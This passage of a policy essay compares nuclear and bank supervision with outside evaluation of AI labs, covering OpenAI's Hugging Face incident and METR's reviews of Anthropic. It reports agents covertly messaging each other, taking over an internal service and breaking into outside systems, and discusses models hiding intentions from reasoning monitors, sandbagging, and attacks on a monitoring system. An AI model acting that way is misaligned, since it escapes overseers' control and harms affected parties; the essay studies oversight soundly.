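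In March, workers repairing the nozzles found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout. According to a 2004 GAO review, they knew about several warning signs but did not recognise how serious they were. Boric acid had built up on the reactor, and air filters were clogging with rust so fast that staff had to replace them every day or two instead of about once a month. The NRC still gave the plant good safety ratings. Similarly, an evaluator embedded at an AI lab may read every log but mistake six bad runs for noise if they lack the expertise to interpret them.

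FirstEnergy also misled the NRC to win the delay, overstating how thorough its earlier inspections of the reactor had been. Acid deposits had hidden parts of the surface during those inspections. Resident inspectors could in principle have checked the company's claims, but the company made them to officials at headquarters, who were relying on documents and presentations to decide.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had decided against forcing an early shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The NRC's chairman disputed that finding. Officials had also come to expect absolute proof of danger before they would act. Thiokol's engineers felt that NASA had expected the same of them the night before Challenger's launch.

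The penalties came slowly:

- In 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine up to that time.
- In 2006, the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.
- Juries convicted two employees, in 2007 and 2008, of concealing information from the NRC or making false statements. Both got probation and small fines. A third defendant, a contractor, was acquitted.

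An NRC licensing board later found that the agency had not proved one of the convicted men knew the statements were false, and lifted the agency's ban on his working in the industry. A reviewer may struggle to tell a lie from a careless answer even after years of litigation.

FirstEnergy's penalties came to about $33 million, and the two-year shutdown of the plant cost about $600 million. The company's false statements had let it run the plant for only about seven weeks past the original deadline. Managers who knew about the hole would have had little reason to risk so much for seven weeks of operation, so they probably did not know how bad the damage was. They had avoided a thorough inspection and then vouched for what they had not seen. A developer does the same when it skips a test and then says its model has no problems.

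### Confidential reviews by other operators

American nuclear operators also review each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, then scores it from 1 to 5.

INPO keeps its reports from the public and has no power to shut down a plant. But the chief executives of the nuclear companies learn each other's scores at a private meeting, and a poor score can raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO shared reports with the NRC on the condition that the agency would not publish them. A public interest group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, partly because releasing them might have stopped the industry from volunteering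 such information.

Plant staff can admit a weakness to INPO's reviewers without it appearing in the news, and the reviewers often know how another plant solved the same problem. In the small model, that help reduces the downside of disclosing a problem. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO began its work. But the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

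The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that private criticism needs to be backed by some power to enforce it. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and its top executives soon left. INPO's reviewers also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

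AI labs would find this kind of review harder to copy. Nuclear operators of that period mostly sold electricity in separate territories, and an accident at one plant threatened all of them, so they had much to gain and little to lose by helping each other. AI labs compete for the same customers, and they would probably be very reluctant to let a rival's engineers read their training logs.

### Narrower bank supervision since 2025

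US regulators have recently moved towards making fewer formal criticisms. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) reported that the Fed planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30%. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), updated in April, lets examiners raise lesser shortcomings as nonbinding observations and tells them to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's main regulator instead of repeating it.

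The OCC and the FDIC went further with a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. An examiner who wants a bank to correct something can issue a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may now do this only if a practice either breaks a banking law, or departs from prudent standards and has caused or could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Examiners can still mention other weaknesses, but the bank need not tell its board about them or act on them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

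Supporters of the rule argued that examiners had been wasting banks' time on paperwork. The OCC (2026) cites Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on financial risk, and that bank had 31 open findings but still did not deal with the most important one. Opponents replied that poor procedures can be an early sign of losses, and that the rule would discourage examiners from raising risks early. The agencies said this did not match their experience.

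Both sides have a point about Silicon Valley Bank, because its supervisors had too many findings and were too slow to press the important one. A narrower rule helps limit the number of findings, but it could make a hesitant examiner even slower, since she must now be ready to show that harm is reasonably likely. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review of the bank's failure. In her view, its early results support changes in how supervisors report (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

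*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) describes another change, in which the Federal Reserve will divide its supervision into five regions, each under one leader. Clearer responsibility might have sped up decisions about Silicon Valley Bank. The move from Little Rock shows what can happen when a region loses nearly all its supervisors, but it is a poor guide to the effect of cutting staff by a third.

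### Powers that a voluntary evaluator lacks

Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants don't need the company's permission to be there, and their agencies can act if they meet resistance. A bank examiner's agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and can do so immediately if waiting might ruin the bank. It can also fine both the bank and individual bankers. The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down at once.

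An AI evaluator such as METR works at a lab under an agreement. The lab decides how much access to offer and can decline to renew the agreement. The evaluator can't question an engineer under oath or order anyone to fix a model. Its main sanction is to publish what it found, or to say that it didn't see enough, as far as the agreement allows.

Lying to a federal examiner or inspector is a crime, and the two Davis-Besse employees were convicted of it. An engineer who falsely tells a private evaluator that her model never rewrites its tests would not normally be committing that crime, although the lab could dismiss her. In the small model, a voluntary evaluator can raise *q*, the chance that a hidden problem surfaces, but the lab decides the penalty *P* for hiding it unless a law sets one.

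## OpenAI's outside investigators and the dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. About five weeks after the investigators published their findings, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed their technical contact and two of his colleagues. The investigators had no power to block anything, so if OpenAI's staff became less candid afterwards, it was not because the investigators had a veto.

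### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's chief scientist attributed the company's failure to notice the break-in to missing monitoring. That may explain why nobody saw it happen, but staff had seen earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other on an internal software service in May. Staff noticed something wrong on four occasions:

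| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
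| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to the same kind of test | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

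The late-May team and the June responders both knew about the message board, but the information got lost between teams and never reached the leaders in charge on 5 July. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone hid it, which fits the hypothesis that information about problems gets lost for reasons unrelated to a veto. However, OpenAI has not explained why the late-May observation went no further. The team may have reported it to someone who thought it was minor, or it may have kept quiet to avoid interrupting a training run. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was still reviewing how it had handled them.

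Staff may also have got used to such behaviour. In a letter to the company, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that an OpenAI employee had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is accurate, it resembles how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings, although one remark is weak evidence about a whole company.

OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it would have had to show that continuing was safe. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before Challenger's launch. It also means that an employee with an uncertain worry no longer has to prove that the danger is real. But the rule depends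 on an alert reaching the right people, and the late-May observation apparently didn't.

### Six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data, for a total of six days.

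The outside investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI set the period the outside investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. Both reports came out on 26 August. The outsiders' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but only OpenAI's covers the missed warnings in any detail. The outsiders didn't read OpenAI's report before it came out, and their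 task didn't include checking its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

The outside investigators reported that several OpenAI researchers told them the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the researchers may have learned this only while investigating the incident.

Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask whether it had restricted the investigation. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week. Wijk and colleagues largely confirm the one-week limit, but say that OpenAI gave them additional data when they asked. Blumenthal also mentioned another possible missed warning. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and they suggested that OpenAI knew about the posts by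 June. He asked OpenAI when it had found out and when it had informed its board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. For example, it let them quote at most thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but they can hold the investigators accountable if it proves false.

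METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An examiner at the New York Fed had a similar worry about criticising Goldman Sachs.

### The dismissals

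On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

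On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on earlier press reports. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had previously been integral to the job. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest models to the news site The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

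They gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. The letter says that he believed he was following company policies and norms, and that internal policies on the incident "were being developed in real time".
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
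- Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it does not dismiss employees for doing so. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' safety work.

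OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled. It also did not directly answer a reporter's questions about which policies they had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns, Bot Mutiny reports. Press coverage mentioned no outside review of either side's account.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them. A company investigating a serious security breach has good reason to control what information gets out, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The researchers' account is also hard to check, since it relies on their memory of what OpenAI told them.

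### What colleagues could learn from it

OpenAI's remaining staff must decide what is safe to say without knowing which account is right. An engineer who knew exactly which rule Korbak broke could follow it and still speak freely to METR, but one who doesn't know may avoid evaluators altogether.

Even a slight fear of dismissal can matter in the small model of disclosure. Suppose an engineer tells an outside evaluator about the six runs in which her model cheated. She expects to lose 10 from blame, and there is a one in ten chance that the evaluator's report delays the release, a loss of 5. Disclosure then makes sense for her if the chance that the problem surfaces anyway is above 0.16. If she also thinks there is a 2% chance that she will lose her job for talking to the evaluator, a loss of 500, her expected loss from disclosure rises by 10 and the threshold rises to 0.32. She can have this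 fear without believing that OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns, as long as she can't rule it out.

The dismissals could also have the opposite effect, by helping to preserve evaluators' access. If staff had been passing sensitive material to outsiders without permission, the company might have become more reluctant to let evaluators in at all. But enforcing the rules works best if the employees who deal with evaluators know what the rules are.

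There is little evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted. The dismissed researchers who wrote the letter were describing other people's fear, and they had an interest in showing that their dismissal had done harm. They may still have been in a good position to know how staff felt, since their former colleagues could speak to them more freely than to a reporter.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). METR was among the assessors it announced the following month, so OpenAI did not end that work.

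### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls the first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they may find problems while they are still fairly easy to fix, which a late review can't do.

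Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would detect it. The team will first look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, then test the models and examine how they have behaved inside the company. It plans to publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

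METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests the firm values its independence.

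Depending on the assessment, the outsiders may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. They can also talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

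The difference matters because an employee can come across a problem nobody asked her to look for. In May, the first warnings appeared in training runs for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. An assessor with access to only one other run could easily have missed them. Nothing published shows that the three researchers' dismissal was the reason for the narrower access, though it may look like what they had feared.

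The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. According to Apollo, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. On paper, these terms protect an unwelcome finding better than the August terms, which let OpenAI remove anything that was not already public. A company might still insist on confidentiality more often when the detail is also embarrassing.

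A short delay in publishing a finding could give OpenAI time to fix a security flaw before attackers read about it. A delay past a model's release would do more damage, because nobody outside the company could use the finding to argue against the release.

### When employees' words need the company's attestation

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with employees. It can use such information only if OpenAI formally attests that a specific claim is true, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

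This could make employees more candid. Suppose the engineer tells one of Apollo's assessors that her model rewrote the tests in 6 of 300 runs, and the assessor then finds those runs in the team's log. Apollo can publish the finding from the log without mentioning her. Similarly, a pilot's report to NASA can alert the FAA to a hazard without revealing who noticed it. The engineer can also share a suspicion without worrying that it will appear in a public report as fact. OpenAI may be more willing to let its staff talk to outsiders for the same reason.

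An attestation could also be more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI couldn't blame a misinformed engineer if it turned out to be false. And since Apollo can report a refusal to attest, readers may suspect bad news when OpenAI stays silent, as Grossman's buyers did. That would give OpenAI a reason to attest to claims that are less damaging than what readers might imagine. But OpenAI may also refuse because it can't confirm a claim or because the details are confidential, and readers can't easily distinguish those refusals from an attempt to hide a problem.

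The term helps much less when nobody wrote the problem down. If the engineer saw the six runs, changed a setting and kept no record, Apollo may be unable to establish independently what happened, and publication would then depend on OpenAI. Yet assessors most need to interview staff about undocumented problems, and an engineer who expects her account to go no further may not bother to give it.

Asking for an attestation could also expose her, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only four people worked on the model, their manager may guess who mentioned the six runs. After the October dismissals, an engineer might worry about this even if she had permission to talk to the assessor. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for documents first and asking OpenAI only when it found none, but the remaining requests would concern the problems that the fewest people knew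 about.

The term probably encourages candour about problems that left a trace and discourages it about others. It might work reasonably well for Apollo's main task, because models leave extensive logs, but it suits questions about the company's staff less well. In August, Wijk and colleagues could report what several OpenAI researchers had told them about the message boards, subject to OpenAI's right to redact it. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed an attestation or other evidence to report this.

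Findings about a company's culture would be even harder to publish. NASA's investigators learned about the silence around Starliner from interviews. If OpenAI's employees told Apollo that the dismissals had made them afraid to speak, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo established it another way, perhaps through an anonymous survey.

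## METR's reviews of Anthropic, from written reports to staff-level access

A year before Apollo agreed to seek attestations from OpenAI, METR asked Anthropic for something similar. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports between August 2025 and November 2026. Its access grew from a draft and a list of questions to desks in the company's offices, but it could never block a release. For each step, we can ask what METR learned that Anthropic had not volunteered.

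### A follow-up question in 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written in summer 2025, assesses the risk that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It puts the risk at very low but not negligible. Both models were already in use, and Anthropic described the report as practice for duties it might face later. No launch depended on the answer, so the company had less to lose by being candid than an engineer would three weeks before a release.

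METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft with the company's planned redactions marked. Soon afterwards, it shared a draft critique by one of its internal teams. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment would rely. It asked the company to confirm or reject each one, with a brief explanation. Among them were these:

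- Anthropic had not trained the model to quietly hide a dangerous ability.
- Training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or cheating in its written reasoning.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

The last item resembles the statement that a buyer must be able to verify in Milgrom's theory: "I have reported everything I know." To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that a colleague could notice a false one, and to let METR interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them, and other employees, privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the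 company's. One interview is very little evidence, and an employee who knew of a problem but was afraid of her manager would probably not have volunteered.

METR achieved more with a follow-up question about how Anthropic had trained a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop writing about cheating but still cheat. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure "may not have been negligible" and revised parts of its report.

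Nothing METR published suggests that Anthropic had been hiding this. The company apparently believed its answer but had not checked it thoroughly. The answer mattered because METR's main disagreement with the report was that the model might have learned to pursue unwanted goals without writing about them. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

METR learned less from its other questions. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. As the hospital inspectors found, a low number of reports may only mean that people did not report the problems they saw.

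### Reviewing the first draft as well as the last

METR's published 2025 review covered the final draft of Anthropic's report. It raised 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of the review. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between, so the public got a better report but learned about the weaker draft mainly from a footnote.

In 2026, METR began publishing separate reviews of the report it first received and of the revised one, and told readers to rely on the first review. This gives a lab a reason to be careful from the start. A lab could get around this by asking for informal comments before it submits anything, and a few METR staff, acting as individuals, had commented on early drafts of the 2025 report.

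METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests of the model's intentions had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before a release does not have.

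That month METR also published the results of a more practical test. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Candour from Anthropic's staff could not have replaced this test, because people can't disclose weaknesses they don't know about.

METR's most critical review came in May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

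METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Judging the conclusion separately from the argument is useful because a lab can be right about a risk and still give the public poor reasons to believe it. A reviewer who could only approve or block the model would have approved it without revealing that the argument was weak.

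The miscounted answer was a small and probably innocent error. An outsider could find it only by seeing the individual responses, which shows why reviewers ask for raw data instead of a summary. The engineer's board would have the same reason to ask for the 300 runs.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also tried a procedure with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported to each company privately, and the companies then approved what it could disclose. METR states in the published version, released in May, that the companies made no redactions important to the conclusions except those noted in the text. This procedure lets a company answer an evaluator's questions before arguing about what gets published.

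### An incident that turned up in the paperwork

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

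Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to hand over evidence. Similarly, it had reconsidered its training in 2025 because it had to explain an answer. A developer may prefer not to look for problems, as in the small model of disclosure, but it has to do some looking when an evaluator asks for the underlying records.

These examples can't show how much Anthropic hides, because they wouldn't include any problem it hid successfully. But they suggest that an evaluator with no power to block anything can still find problems the lab had overlooked.

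### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a six-person METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the team company equipment, a place to work, and permission to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

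Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR will publish its findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had carried out under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it redacted nothing. A much larger assessment followed on 5 November:

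| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models might act against their developer | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | The internal Risk Report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
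| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The contracts gave reviewers less freedom in the first review than in the second, but in practice Anthropic interfered less with the first, probably because a short review based on one document contained little that a competitor could use. Even an unused veto can influence a review, since reviewers may avoid writing what they expect the company to block. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusions.

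The November assessment began in August, two months before the announcement, so it is better evidence of what close access can produce than of how the October terms will work.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined data on computing power, staff numbers, use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

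Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. That score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, though the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable assumptions. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

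In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. This disagreement is a mild sign that people spoke freely, since employees repeating an agreed answer would have sounded more alike. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

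METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

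The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt, much as someone preparing a slide for the board might reduce 6 bad runs in 300 to "minor known issues". Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined that the actual factor was 1.5.

Under Anthropic's policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress once capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Crossing that threshold can make outside review compulsory when a Risk Report is heavily redacted. An estimate just under a company's own threshold therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as pollution readings in Gujarat, too many of which fell just under the legal limit.

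One estimate can't establish a pattern, though, and Anthropic gave METR the private wording that made the comparison possible. Anthropic was also already inviting outside reviews that its policy did not yet require, so it may have gained little by staying below the threshold. By early November, it was telling prospective investors in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

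METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold more directly in a second document, and Anthropic let it publish the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

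### Candour towards METR and candour towards the public

Anthropic was fairly candid with METR about the speed of its research, but much less candid with everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had been free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

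Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. The concern about speeding up rivals is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing details that enable it could increase the danger. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it covers nearly everything that would let an outsider judge how fast the company is moving.

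In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small and which METR found reasonable. In November 2026, METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, Brinsa notes, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". The share of METR's best evidence that nobody else could see grew as its access increased.

Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so she had to interpret it from the outside. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause. The published benchmark scores give readers some evidence of the doubling, but METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause are redacted, so readers must take METR's word for it.

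The evidence on speed is also uncertain. The acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence would help decide between these explanations.

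Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version. Suppose Anthropic has 20 useful pieces of evidence. With a right to redact, it might show METR 18 and let it publish 6. Without that right, it might show METR only 8, all of which METR could publish. The public would then see more evidence, but METR's conclusion would rest on 8 pieces instead of 18. Allowing redactions is better only if readers have good reason to trust METR.

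Anthropic publishes a good deal that it could have kept private. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found much new and sometimes alarming information in the 186-page August report, and considered it reassuring on balance, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. An evaluator with access to the private version is one of the few people who can check for such omissions.

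### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

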